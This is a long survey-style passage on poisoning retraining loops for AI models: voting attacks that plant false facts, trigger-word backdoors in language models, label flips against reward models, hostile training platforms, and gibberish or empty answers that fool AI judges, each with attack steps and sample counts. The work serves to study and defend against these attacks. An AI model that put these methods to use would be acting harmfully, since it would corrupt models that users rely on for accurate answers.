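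Zhao and colleagues' condition for limiting such drift, α above 1 − 1/K, also guarantees that the loop converges to a single end state. If the outputs of two versions of a model differ by 1%, their pools of K candidates can be matched up so that the pools differ at most K% of the time. If the selectors follow the same rule in both cases, their picks cannot differ more often than the pools do. Picks make up only a fraction 1 − α of the next training set, so the next two versions differ by at most (1 − α) · K%. The condition makes (1 − α) · K less than 1, so the difference shrinks in every round and all starting points lead to the same end state.

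The theorem covers random variation among raters, not organised groups, but this part of the argument works for any fixed way of choosing, including that of a mixed crowd of honest users and attackers. In the example, if the reference data is free of the bad answer, a model that never gives the bad answer will never start giving it. This is one end state, and above 1 − 1/K it is the only one, so the bad answer disappears even if attackers make all the selections.

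Below that level, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges. With two answers and pools of two, it always converges, but it can have more than one end state. At α = 10% in the table above, a model that never gives the bad answer stays at 0%, while any other starting point leads to 44%. If every selector is hostile, the bad answer survives at any α below 1 − 1/K. No α below that threshold can therefore be enough against every possible crowd, although the table shows that a much smaller α can be enough against a particular one.

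The threshold rises as pools grow and approaches 100% for very large K. But the paper's separate result for infinite pools requires much less. If the reference data includes some of the most popular outputs, any positive α leads to convergence. Zhao and colleagues list the effect of pool size among their open questions. The infinite-pool result offers little reassurance about attacks because it assumes that raters deviate from the shared preference independently from one candidate to the next, whereas attackers deviate together and always in the same direction.

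### Two groups with separate favourites

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* analyses selection by two groups with different preferences. Each selection uses the first group's reward function with probability q and the second group's with probability 1 − q. The paper divides the outputs into those nearly optimal for the first group, those nearly optimal for the second, and the rest. Under its assumptions, the rest disappear, and with very large pools the nearly optimal outputs for both groups survive.

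How the output divides between them depends on what the paper calls leakage, the tendency of one group to pick the other group's favourite. Two numbers between 0 and 1 measure it. The first, κ₁, limits how strongly the first group's choices favour the second group's outputs relative to its own, and κ₂ does the same for the second group. In the long run, the share of the first group's favourites lies between

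(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

provided that q is larger than κ₁ and 1 − q is larger than κ₂. If neither group ever picks the other's favourite, both numbers are zero and the share is exactly q.

The two-answer example fits this framework if the first group is the honest users, with q = 1 − φ. Their leakage is (1 − h)/h, or two thirds when h = 60%. The attackers' leakage is zero because they never pick the good answer. With φ = 10%, the formula puts the good answer's share of the output between 70% and 90%. The share settles at 70%, the lower limit. The attackers exploit the honest users' mild preferences and, because they never compromise, give up no share in return.

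The paper interprets the outcome as a bargain. In the theory of bargaining that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, a fair compromise maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with no agreement. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects that side's influence. Suppose the model gives the honest group's favourite a share a of the output. Measured against a model that makes only the other side's favourite, the honest group's gain is proportional to a and the other group's gain to 1 − a. The weighted product is then proportional to

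a^(1 − φ) · (1 − a)^φ

and it is largest when a = 1 − φ. Without leakage, this is also where the retraining loop ends. A group that makes 10% of the selections gets 10% of the output.

This result is attractive when users have different tastes in art, because a minority does not have to lose everything. But saboteurs also get a share in proportion to their votes, because neither the loop nor the bargaining formula distinguishes an unusual taste from a wish to cause harm. If accounts are cheap, saboteurs can buy influence at a fixed price. Whether that matters depends on the output. A model that draws 10% of its pictures in an unpopular style is a nuisance, but one that gives a dangerous medical answer 10% of the time may be unusable.

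The paper's simulations of the idealised rule agree with the theory. When a group had a weight of 10%, its favourites ended up as 9.0% to 9.5% of the output, depending on how far apart the two groups' preferences were. The image experiment described earlier fits the theory less well, because groups with 10% to 30% of the selections left almost no trace, whereas proportional shares would have produced much more variety. Small pools may explain this, since the smaller of two equally determined groups always loses in the end when pools contain two images. Errors in retraining could also have eliminated the rarer images.

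In a further experiment, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, generated 500 texts in each of 30 rounds, and two automated judges selected among them, one for helpfulness and the other for safety. When only one judge selected, the model got worse by the other's standard. When each made half of the selections, the model stayed competitive on both, and its wording stayed more varied. This loop is more realistic than those in the image experiments, but the researchers combined the judges only in equal shares, so the experiment doesn't show how small a hostile group would have to be before it had no effect on the model.

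### An owner who selects first

So far, everyone has selected from the same pool. Many developers filter a model's outputs themselves before users see or share them. In *The Alignment Game*, the owner of a model selects first and the public then selects from what the retrained model produces. The outcome depends on how far their favourites overlap:

- If both have the same favourites, only these survive.
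- If their favourites overlap partly, only the outputs that are favourites of both survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, only the owner's favourites survive, and among these the public's preferred ones win.

If this is right, the damage a hostile public can do is limited, because it can decide only between outputs that the owner considers equally good. A developer who filters for politeness but not for accuracy would rate a polite falsehood and a polite truth equally, and attackers could then select the falsehood. The paper also proves that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its preferences, so attackers in this model do best by voting for what they want.

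However, the owner's advantage depends on the paper's simplifying assumption that the next model reproduces what the owner selected, without giving the public's choices equal weight. If the developer instead trained on the outputs that pass both selections, and the pools were very large, each round would multiply an output's share by e raised to the owner's reward and by e raised to the public's reward, then rescale the shares. The order of the two selections would make no difference, and the output with the highest sum of the two rewards would come to dominate. A public with strong enough preferences could therefore override the owner, except on outputs the owner blocks completely.

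Even a mild filter can help. Suppose each pool has two answers, and the public, including its attackers, picks the bad answer in 60% of mixed pairs. The owner filters first, picking the good answer in 60% of mixed pairs, and the developer trains on what passes both stages. While the bad answer is rare, the owner's selection reduces its share by 20% and the public's selection then raises it by 20%, so it falls by 4% each round. Once the bad answer dominates, the good answer's share falls by 4% each round instead, so a filter of this strength can keep a bad answer from spreading but cannot remove it later.

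The experiments in *The Alignment Game* only partly support its theory. In a simulation with points on a plane, the owner's preferred region prevailed when it did not overlap with the public's. In a test with GPT-2, an older language model, the owner preferred short responses and the public preferred responses of five or six words. The average length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's target as one to three words in one place, which would make this result a compromise that neither side wanted, and as three to four words in another, which would make it a win for the owner.

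The paper also proves that if the two sides disagree, a loop of this kind cannot have all three of these desirable properties: preserving what each side alone likes best, giving both sides equal influence, and reaching a result that does not depend on the starting model. For a developer who expects sabotage, equal influence is the easiest of the three to give up. An owner's veto over outputs is useful because the public cannot outvote it, but the drawback is that honest users cannot outvote it either.

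### What the calculations leave out

All these results assume that each new model reproduces the selected mix exactly. Wei and Zhang list this among the limitations of their analysis, since real training is noisy and may stop early. Chance matters most for rare outputs. If a developer keeps 2,500 outputs per round and each has a 0.04% chance of being the bad answer, the training set contains one copy on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it contains none. An attack that should succeed according to the formula can therefore fail at the start by chance.

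The calculations also keep h fixed, although people may get used to what a model shows them. In the model of Wei and colleagues, each output has a set of features, and users' tastes move part of the way towards the average features of the model's output after every round. They prove that without reference data, once a single output makes up nearly all of what the model produces and users' tastes are close enough to its features, its share rises to 100% through the users' own choices. An attacker would then have to hold a majority of the output only until tastes had shifted, and could then stop paying for votes. With fixed tastes, honest users would start to reverse the damage as soon as the attack ended.

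Changing tastes also make it harder to guarantee that reference data will stabilise the loop. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, one round of selection can magnify the difference between two models by a factor of at most K. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, the limit depends on how sharply users distinguish between outputs. At a sharpness of 1, where the odds of users choosing the best possible output over the worst are about 7 to 1, the limit is about 139. A guarantee based on this limit alone would require more than 99% reference data. The true requirement is probably much lower, because the limit has to hold for every possible pair of models.

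Most importantly, the formulas leave out generalisation. They treat every output as a separate item whose share changes only through its own selections, but a neural network that learns to give one answer more often also changes its answers to similar questions. Votes for a false statement in one conversation may make related falsehoods more likely elsewhere, including some the model had never produced. Honest votes on related questions may also protect an obscure question on which attackers outnumber everyone else. The thresholds for a single question could therefore be too high or too low for a real language model.

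Finally, the update rule describes training on selected outputs only. Many developers also train on the rejected outputs, or on a thumbs up or thumbs down for a single answer. Votes can then make some outputs less likely as well as others more likely, and their effect depends on both the training method and the attacker's share of the votes.

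## One user with a vote button: planting false facts in a language model

Users of a chat service write prompts as well as vote on answers, so an attacker can try to prompt the output they want instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user could achieve with prompts and votes alone. Their simulated attacker can give any answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but cannot write or edit the model's answers. The attacker tries to make the model repeat a false claim to other users after the developer retrains it on the votes.

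### Why an even chance works best

Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe an animal that does not exist. A plain question would almost never produce such an answer, so the attacker writes a prompt that asks the model to choose at random between a harmless statement and a false one. The attacker then upvotes the response if it gives the false statement and downvotes it if it gives the harmless one.

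A short calculation shows why the odds should be about even. Let p be the probability that the prompt produces the false statement. In the simplest kind of preference tuning, which raises the log-probability of each approved answer, one vote for the false statement raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because there is little left to gain once the statement is almost certain. The attacker can cast this vote in only a fraction p of attempts. The average effect of a prompt is therefore proportional to

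p · (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 if p is 50%, 0.09 if p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 if p is 1%. Votes against the harmless statement have the same average effect, so casting both kinds of vote doubles the speed without changing the best value of p. A product of the same form, b(1 − b), determined how fast a bad answer spreads in pools of two.

Models follow such prompts fairly well. GPT-5 gave the unwanted statement in 43% of 150 attempts, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B did so in about 47%. Another small model, Zephyr-7B-beta, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with other text.

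The harder part is carrying the change over to ordinary conversations, where nobody offers the model two statements. To do this, the attacker can end the prompt with the plain question, so that the votes also link the false statement to that question.

### What 200 hostile examples changed

Hillel and colleagues used the two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their main results come from Zephyr, which they trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). This form of preference tuning learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data that stood in for honest users.

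The researchers then tested the model in two ways. In a forced-choice test, it chose between a true and a false statement. In an open-ended test, it answered a plain question, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer contained the attacker's content.

| What the attacker promoted | Forced choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | From 5% to 51%, or 65% with the plain question added | No effect at this scale |
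| False financial news | From 34% to 81% | No effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The false news consisted of plausible headlines, such as one reporting a sudden fall in the stock market. The insecure code turned off a security check on the connection to a website, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. A program with this flaw still works, so the person who asked for it may not notice the problem.

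The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short version of a standard exam for language models, scores stayed at around 60% after the attack with invented animals and rose by about 2% after the one with false news. A developer who relied on such a test before releasing a new version would not notice the attack.

Random guessing on the forced-choice test would give 50%, so at 51% the model had gone from rejecting the invented animal to choosing at about chance. That is a large change, but not a firm preference for the falsehood. According to the appendix, one file of invented facts supplied both the training and test statements, so some test questions may have repeated sentences from the training data.

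### Few false facts in open-ended answers

The attack on facts largely failed on open questions, which are the kind users mostly ask. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them hostile, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animals and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. An attacker would have needed 5,000 votes, half of all the feedback, for a result that most users would never see.

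The training method itself can plant facts. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data as replies to the plain question, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of forced choices and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. The false answers also had to make up 10% of the 2,000 examples. The voting attack is therefore probably weakest at the step from the special prompt to the ordinary question. The special prompt and the forced-choice test both show the model the true and false statements, while an open question shows it neither and leaves it many other possible answers.

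This problem does not arise with insecure code, because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more common. Hillel and colleagues similarly explain that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to introduce a new concept that contradicts what it has learned. This makes bad coding habits a more urgent concern for an operator than false facts about invented animals.

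A study without votes also found a gap between forced choices and later use. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, each on texts with 1,000 false statements that named the wrong capital for a country. In direct comparisons, the models favoured the false capital over the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cards. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

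Direct questions can also make a problem look smaller than it is. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In 15 of 36 open-ended answers, the model said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts had not mentioned arson. The answers that asserted arrests often left out the false number from the posts, so a check for that exact number would have missed many of them.

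### A weaker effect under another training method

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They call the effect comparable to that of KTO, but their figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% in forced choices and 5% in open-ended answers. It is not entirely clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model, but either way it is far below the 51% to 65% under KTO.

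The reason may lie in what DPO rewards. For each pair, it tries to increase

log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))

where P is the probability under the current model and P₀ the probability under the model before training. Only the difference between the two answers counts. If a false statement goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand while the rejected answer stays the same, this quantity rises by 4.6, a large improvement by this measure. The model would still almost never give the false statement when asked an open question.

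*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The researchers altered 10% of the pairs in a DPO training set to make a model express negative opinions about AI in response to prompts on the subject. The model learned the preference in the altered pairs, but the text it wrote only partly reflected that preference, and the attack had limited success. The researchers suggest the same explanation, that DPO adjusts the model's preference for one answer over another rather than directly making the attacker's answer likely.

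However, DPO is not safe in general. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), altering 2% of the pairs was enough to attack models that process both images and text with a high success rate. The attacker in that paper writes many candidate pairs and keeps those that score highest on the model under attack. A user with a vote button can neither write the answers nor calculate these scores.

### Number or share

In the false-news test, Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of hostile and honest feedback. When hostile examples made up only about 1% of the data (100 among 10,000 honest ones), the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share of the data.

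Larger experiments gave similar results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, a fixed string of characters was meant to make the model write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

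The same held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number also depends on the learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the model. Raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

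Later studies support the finding within limits. *TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, found that 250 documents were enough for nearly complete success in a model with 410 million parameters. Fifty documents worked part of the time, and more than 250 brought no further gain. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.001% of the training data, it shifted the smallest model's preference by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. The largest model trained on about 20 times as much data, and therefore on about 20 times as much planted text. Its larger shift fits the idea that the number of planted documents matters, although the size of the model may also have contributed.

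These results are consistent with the takeover thresholds, which depend only on the hostile share, because those thresholds apply to each question separately. The honest examples in the false-news experiment had little to do with the attacker's headlines, so the hostile share on the targeted question was close to 100%. Hillel and colleagues call the clean feedback "largely orthogonal", meaning that it pushes the model in unrelated directions and cancels little of the attack. The number of hostile votes then determines whether training moves the model far enough for the attack to succeed, though their share also matters when other people vote on the same claim.

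By the formula for pools of two, slightly more than 110 honest votes would offset 100 hostile ones if honest users saw both statements about the invented animal and rejected the false one 95 to 5. But few honest users would ask about an animal that does not exist, and those who did would usually get the normal answer, without a false one beside it to vote against. Popular topics are better protected because more people ask about them and notice mistakes.

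A backdoor is the extreme case because honest text does not contain the trigger and so cannot contradict what the model learns about it. When true and false statements compete, the share of false ones matters a great deal. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained models on a mixture of true and false versions of the same facts. With 10% false statements, the models preferred the false version in 5% to 9% of cases. With 50% the figure was 27% to 33%, and with 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of false statements rose along with their share. Still, a large minority of false statements was not enough to make the models prefer the false version in most cases when true statements were also present.

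The share of poisoned data can matter for other kinds of attack too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that damage to a model's general command of language grows with the share of corrupted text. It is therefore harder to make a model worse at everything than to change a single answer. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor that would work on any request by corrupting human feedback. The attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, according to the review of earlier work in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

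Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen an attack. They trained a model on 600 exchanges in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an outdated nineteenth-century name. This had little effect on the model's other answers. After the researchers added 20,000 exchanges in which other users got modern bird names, the share of the model's answers to Michael that sounded nineteenth-century rose from 8% to 72%. The model had learned from the contrast that the name Michael made the difference. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding general instruction data instead of the modern bird names did not strengthen it.

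This contrast could hurt someone who plants facts by voting. The special prompt distinguishes the hostile examples, much like the name Michael. Honest conversations on the same topic lack the prompt, so they might teach the model to repeat the falsehood only in reply to such prompts. Other users would then rarely see it. No one has tested this with votes, but it would fit the weak results in open-ended answers.

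### Obstacles on a real service

Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and trained the model once, so they did not test a full retraining loop. More rounds could help the attacker, because if the false statement began to appear in ordinary answers, the attacker could vote for it there without a special prompt, and each round could make it more common.

More rounds could also erase the effect. In one fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 harmless examples after all the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. In another, about 100 examples of the opposite behaviour cut it to below 30%. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also faded when the models were trained on clean data to follow instructions. At the highest dose, the two largest models kept less than 15% of the original shift. Mixing unrelated data with the hostile examples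 thus seems to offer little protection, but long clean training afterwards can help. An attacker might therefore have to vote in every round.

The experiment also assumes that the developer trains on every vote. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI as a company that updates its models with user feedback, but a provider may use only some votes, or use them indirectly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers trained models to predict users' thumbs up but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often voted at the friendly end of a conversation, which rewarded flattery, and they seldom approved of clarifying questions, which rewarded long answers. The team now uses the predictions as one of several scores to rank candidate answers. Votes still influence the selection on such a service, but a few hundred votes for one false claim would have to change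 the predictions enough to outweigh the other scores.

It is also unknown how well the attack would get past commercial providers' filters. The prompts in the experiment are unusual because they dictate two possible answers and ask for a random choice, so a provider that looked for this pattern could probably discard many of them. In open-ended tests, mixing several wordings worked only about 2.5% better than using one, and the researchers did not test whether variety would help the prompts escape a filter. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine, and say they contacted major providers but report no replies.

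The work would not stop a determined attacker. At one minute per vote, one person could cast 200 votes in less than three and a half hours. Limiting how many votes from each account enter the training data, a kind of user-level filtering, would make the attack harder because the attacker would need many accounts.

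## When a corrupted reward model or AI judge does the selecting

When a developer trains directly on votes, each hostile vote adds one bad example. Many developers instead use votes to train a reward model, which scores far more outputs than people could rate. A hostile vote can then affect every later selection, because the same reward model scores every output in every round. As in Wei and Zhang's experiments, the corrupted model makes all the selections, even if attackers supplied only a small part of its training data.

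A reward model can also turn a narrow majority into a unanimous one. Suppose attackers join a crowd of honest voters, and the crowd then picks a bad answer over a good one 51 to 49. If these voters select from pools of two, the bad answer takes about 230 rounds to rise from 1% of the output to half. A reward model that learns from the same votes gives the bad answer a slightly higher score. If the developer always keeps the higher-scoring candidate, the bad answer is chosen from every pair that contains both, and it passes 50% in the seventh round. With pools of four, it reaches 92% after four rounds.

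The same effect works against attackers who fall just short of a majority. At 49 to 51, the bad answer loses every mixed pair and soon disappears, even with large pools, where some copies would have survived selection by human voters. However, reward models also generalise, giving similar outputs similar scores, so an attacker can raise an answer's score by tampering with comparisons between other answers that resemble it.

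### From a universal backdoor to a single answer

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is one of the earliest studies of this kind of attack. The attacker is a paid rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to them and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

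The researchers simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons. They then measured how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safe answer above the harmful one.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Safe answer preferred, no trigger | Safe answer preferred, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
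| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 200 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the data, were enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers whenever the trigger was present. Without the trigger it was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained it to maximise the poisoned reward model's scores, the backdoor appeared only once attackers mislabelled about 5% of the comparisons. At 3%, it worked if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. It also worked, though less well, if training ran twice as long. The researchers suspect that this kind of training tolerates some false labels because honest raters often disagree. They thought that mislabelling 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

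Later work found that attackers with narrower goals need less control over the data. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who used no trigger and could not change prompts or answers. The attacker could only reverse existing labels, and aimed to promote or demote one particular answer. To promote an answer, the attacker reversed comparisons in which the losing answer closely resembled it. The researchers made the task difficult by promoting the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

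For a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, reversing about 90 labels (0.3%) in a dataset of 30,000 safety comparisons was enough to promote or demote a chosen answer with complete success. The promoted answer scored at least as high as every answer the researchers compared it with, and the model's general accuracy hardly changed.

The result is a single run on an unusually vulnerable dataset. It contains many identical or nearly identical answers, so a few reversals can cover most of the comparisons that matter for the target. In other settings the attacks needed more:

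- With product reviews from Amazon, reversing 1% of the labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and 5% gave 100%.
- In Atari video games, 5% gave at most about 50%.
- With two of three simulated robots, even 10% gave only slightly more than 50%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a language model against the poisoned reward model. This time the target was a randomly chosen answer, which the model picked less than 1% of the time without an attack. It picked that answer 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were reversed, and 99% of the time when 5% were. The protection that Rando and Tramèr observed in the second stage of training was therefore much weaker here. The two results are compatible because a backdoor for every harmful request is a far more ambitious goal than one favoured answer.

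*PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) tested a wider range of language models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the strength of the attack. This suggests that attacks strengthen gradually as the share grows, so 5% is probably not a general safety limit. Larger models were not always more resistant.

### How many labels an attacker has to reverse

These experiments show that particular attacks worked, but not how much less tampering a better attack could require. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a minimum amount of tampering for attacks on DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The paper uses a simplified language model that describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and scores the answer by a weighted sum of them.

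Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let s be the probability that the current model assigns to this preference. The comparison then contributes −β · (1 − s) · v to the gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust the weights. Here β is again the penalty weight for moving away from the starting model. If an attacker reverses the label, the contribution becomes β · s · v. The difference is

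β · s · v + β · (1 − s) · v = β · v

Since s has dropped out, each reversal shifts the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training, so an attacker can calculate these shifts in advance. To make training end at a chosen target model, the attacker needs a set of reversals whose shifts add up to −g, where g is the gradient that the clean data would produce at that target.

The features are scaled so that v has a length of at most 2. One reversal therefore shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least

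|g| / (2β)

reversals, where |g| is the length of g. If β = 1 and |g| = 100, no attack with fewer than 50 reversals can hit the target exactly. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can come close to it. A developer could use them to certify that a dataset is safe against a particular target.

The gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar material roughly doubles |g| and the minimum. For a fixed target, the attacker therefore needs a certain share of the data rather than a certain number of items. According to Yang and colleagues, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for attackers who add new comparisons instead of reversing old ones. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues instead found nearly constant numbers, but there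 the clean data had no bearing on the trigger. In the simplified model, all comparisons adjust the same few weights, so honest ones counteract the attack.

An attack may need more reversals than the minimum. Yang and colleagues assume that a successful small attack exists and then study how to find it. Their tests on real comparisons also began with a hidden set of reversals, 7 out of 50 or 10 out of 401, and used the model those reversals would produce as the target. In the smaller test, both search methods found all seven. An attacker with its own target might find that no set of reversals reaches it.

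Attackers can also make an existing attack work with fewer flipped labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, point out that when a reward model has a fixed set of n features, the labels affect its training only through n weighted sums of those labels. If there are far more comparisons than features, many different patterns of labels produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the pattern with the fewest flips.

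They tried this on an attack that reverses 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, the improved version needed 8% to 13% fewer reversals. On one with about 161,000, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, or at best about 5,600 instead of 8,000. But the attack also became weaker on this larger dataset. For the smallest language model, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. On a third dataset, with fewer than 4,000 comparisons, the improved version did not reduce the number of reversals.

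### A hostile training platform

The attacker could be a software maker rather than a rater, since many developers train their models with other people's software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes how a hostile platform could scan the comparisons that a customer uploads, find those on a chosen subject and reverse some or all of them. To customers working on other subjects, the platform would look like any other tool, because it would leave their data unchanged.

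In the simulated case, a customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech. The researchers took 6,192 comparisons. Their classifier flagged a quarter of them as containing hate speech, and the researchers reversed between 25% and 100% of that quarter.

| Share of hate speech comparisons reversed | Share of all comparisons reversed | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
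| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, served as reward models. Even when the platform had reversed every comparison related to hate speech, their accuracy on a general test fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points, because most of the test was about other subjects. On texts related to hate speech, the corrupted reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones.

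Entezami and Naseh then used these reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 for a single pass through the data. The answers scored worse on a clean reward model, and reversing a quarter of the targeted comparisons was enough to make a visible difference. The pattern varied between models, and the largest one also wrote lower-quality answers in general. The researchers report no count of hateful answers and no human ratings, and all their models have fewer than a billion parameters. The experiment shows that the attack is plausible, but not how much harm it would do to a modern chatbot.

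### Judges that accept empty or meaningless answers

Attackers can also leave the judge unchanged and look for outputs it scores wrongly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find meaningless text that scores highly. They needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its inner workings. One of the reward models they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

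On that model, meaningful answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8. The gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same question in 97.6% of cases with one version and in all 800 cases with the other. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never outscored the GPT-5 answer. This suggests that the reward model gives most nonsense low scores, but a search guided by those scores can find the rare exceptions.

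An ordinary chatbot would almost never write such text, so in a retraining loop this weakness matters most if outsiders can submit their own candidates. Very short answers are a more immediate concern, because any model can produce them.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o marked answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Two large open models, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, marked a stock phrase with no content as correct in 60% to 90% of cases. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), summarises these results as error rates as high as 80% to 90% across many models, including commercial ones, which makes the problem sound more uniform than the separate figures suggest.

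Small additions to a normal answer can also raise its score. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a judge with 70 billion parameters graded bad answers from a standard test on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave 37.7% of them a 4 or 5 without any attack, and 80.9% after the researchers inserted certain strings. The starting figure is strikingly high, but it is uncertain because the reported percentages fit a sample of 53 answers rather than the stated 100.

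Empty answers can take over a retraining loop if the judge accepts them more often than ordinary answers. Suppose the developer trains each new model on every answer the judge accepted in the previous round. If the judge accepts empty answers at rate f and ordinary answers at rate a, each round multiplies the odds of an empty answer by f/a. On easy questions with a = 60% and f = 35%, empty answers become rarer. On hard questions with a = 20% and f = 80%, the odds quadruple each round, and empty answers go from 1% to 72% of the output in four rounds. The danger is therefore greatest on the questions that are hardest for the model. This can happen without an attacker if the model occasionally produces empty answers by itself.

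### One training run or many rounds

That calculation goes beyond the experiments. The attacks on reward models described here each poisoned a dataset once and trained on it once, and the tests of deceived judges measured scores without running a retraining loop. Rando and Tramèr mention the lack of repeated rounds as a limitation, since human raters would have marked down some of the poor text their models produced. The main evidence over several rounds is still Wei and Zhang's work on image generators, which a newly corrupted reward model steered in every round.

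In a longer loop, the outcome depends on whether the developer renews the reward model. Suppose a corrupted reward model scores one output 0.5 points higher than the others, although honest users like them all equally. If the developer keeps using it to select from very large pools by the Bradley-Terry rule, each round multiplies the odds of that output by about 1.65. An output that started at 1% of the total makes up 60% after ten rounds.

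New comparisons would work against this, because the more often the favoured output appears, the more chances honest raters have to vote against it. If attackers poison 5% of the first batch and the developer later adds nine clean batches of the same size, the poisoned share falls to 0.5%. Attackers who can keep voting would avoid this dilution.

### Defences for reward models and judges

Wu and colleagues tried several standard defences against poisoned labels. Two remove comparisons that look unusual or that the model has trouble fitting. Another, called ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically. None of the three made a significant difference to the attack on the language-model dataset, even though that attack involved only 0.3% of the labels. But on the Amazon data, with 10% of the labels reversed, ALIBI cut the attack's success from 100% to about 60% for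 promotion and 40% for demotion.

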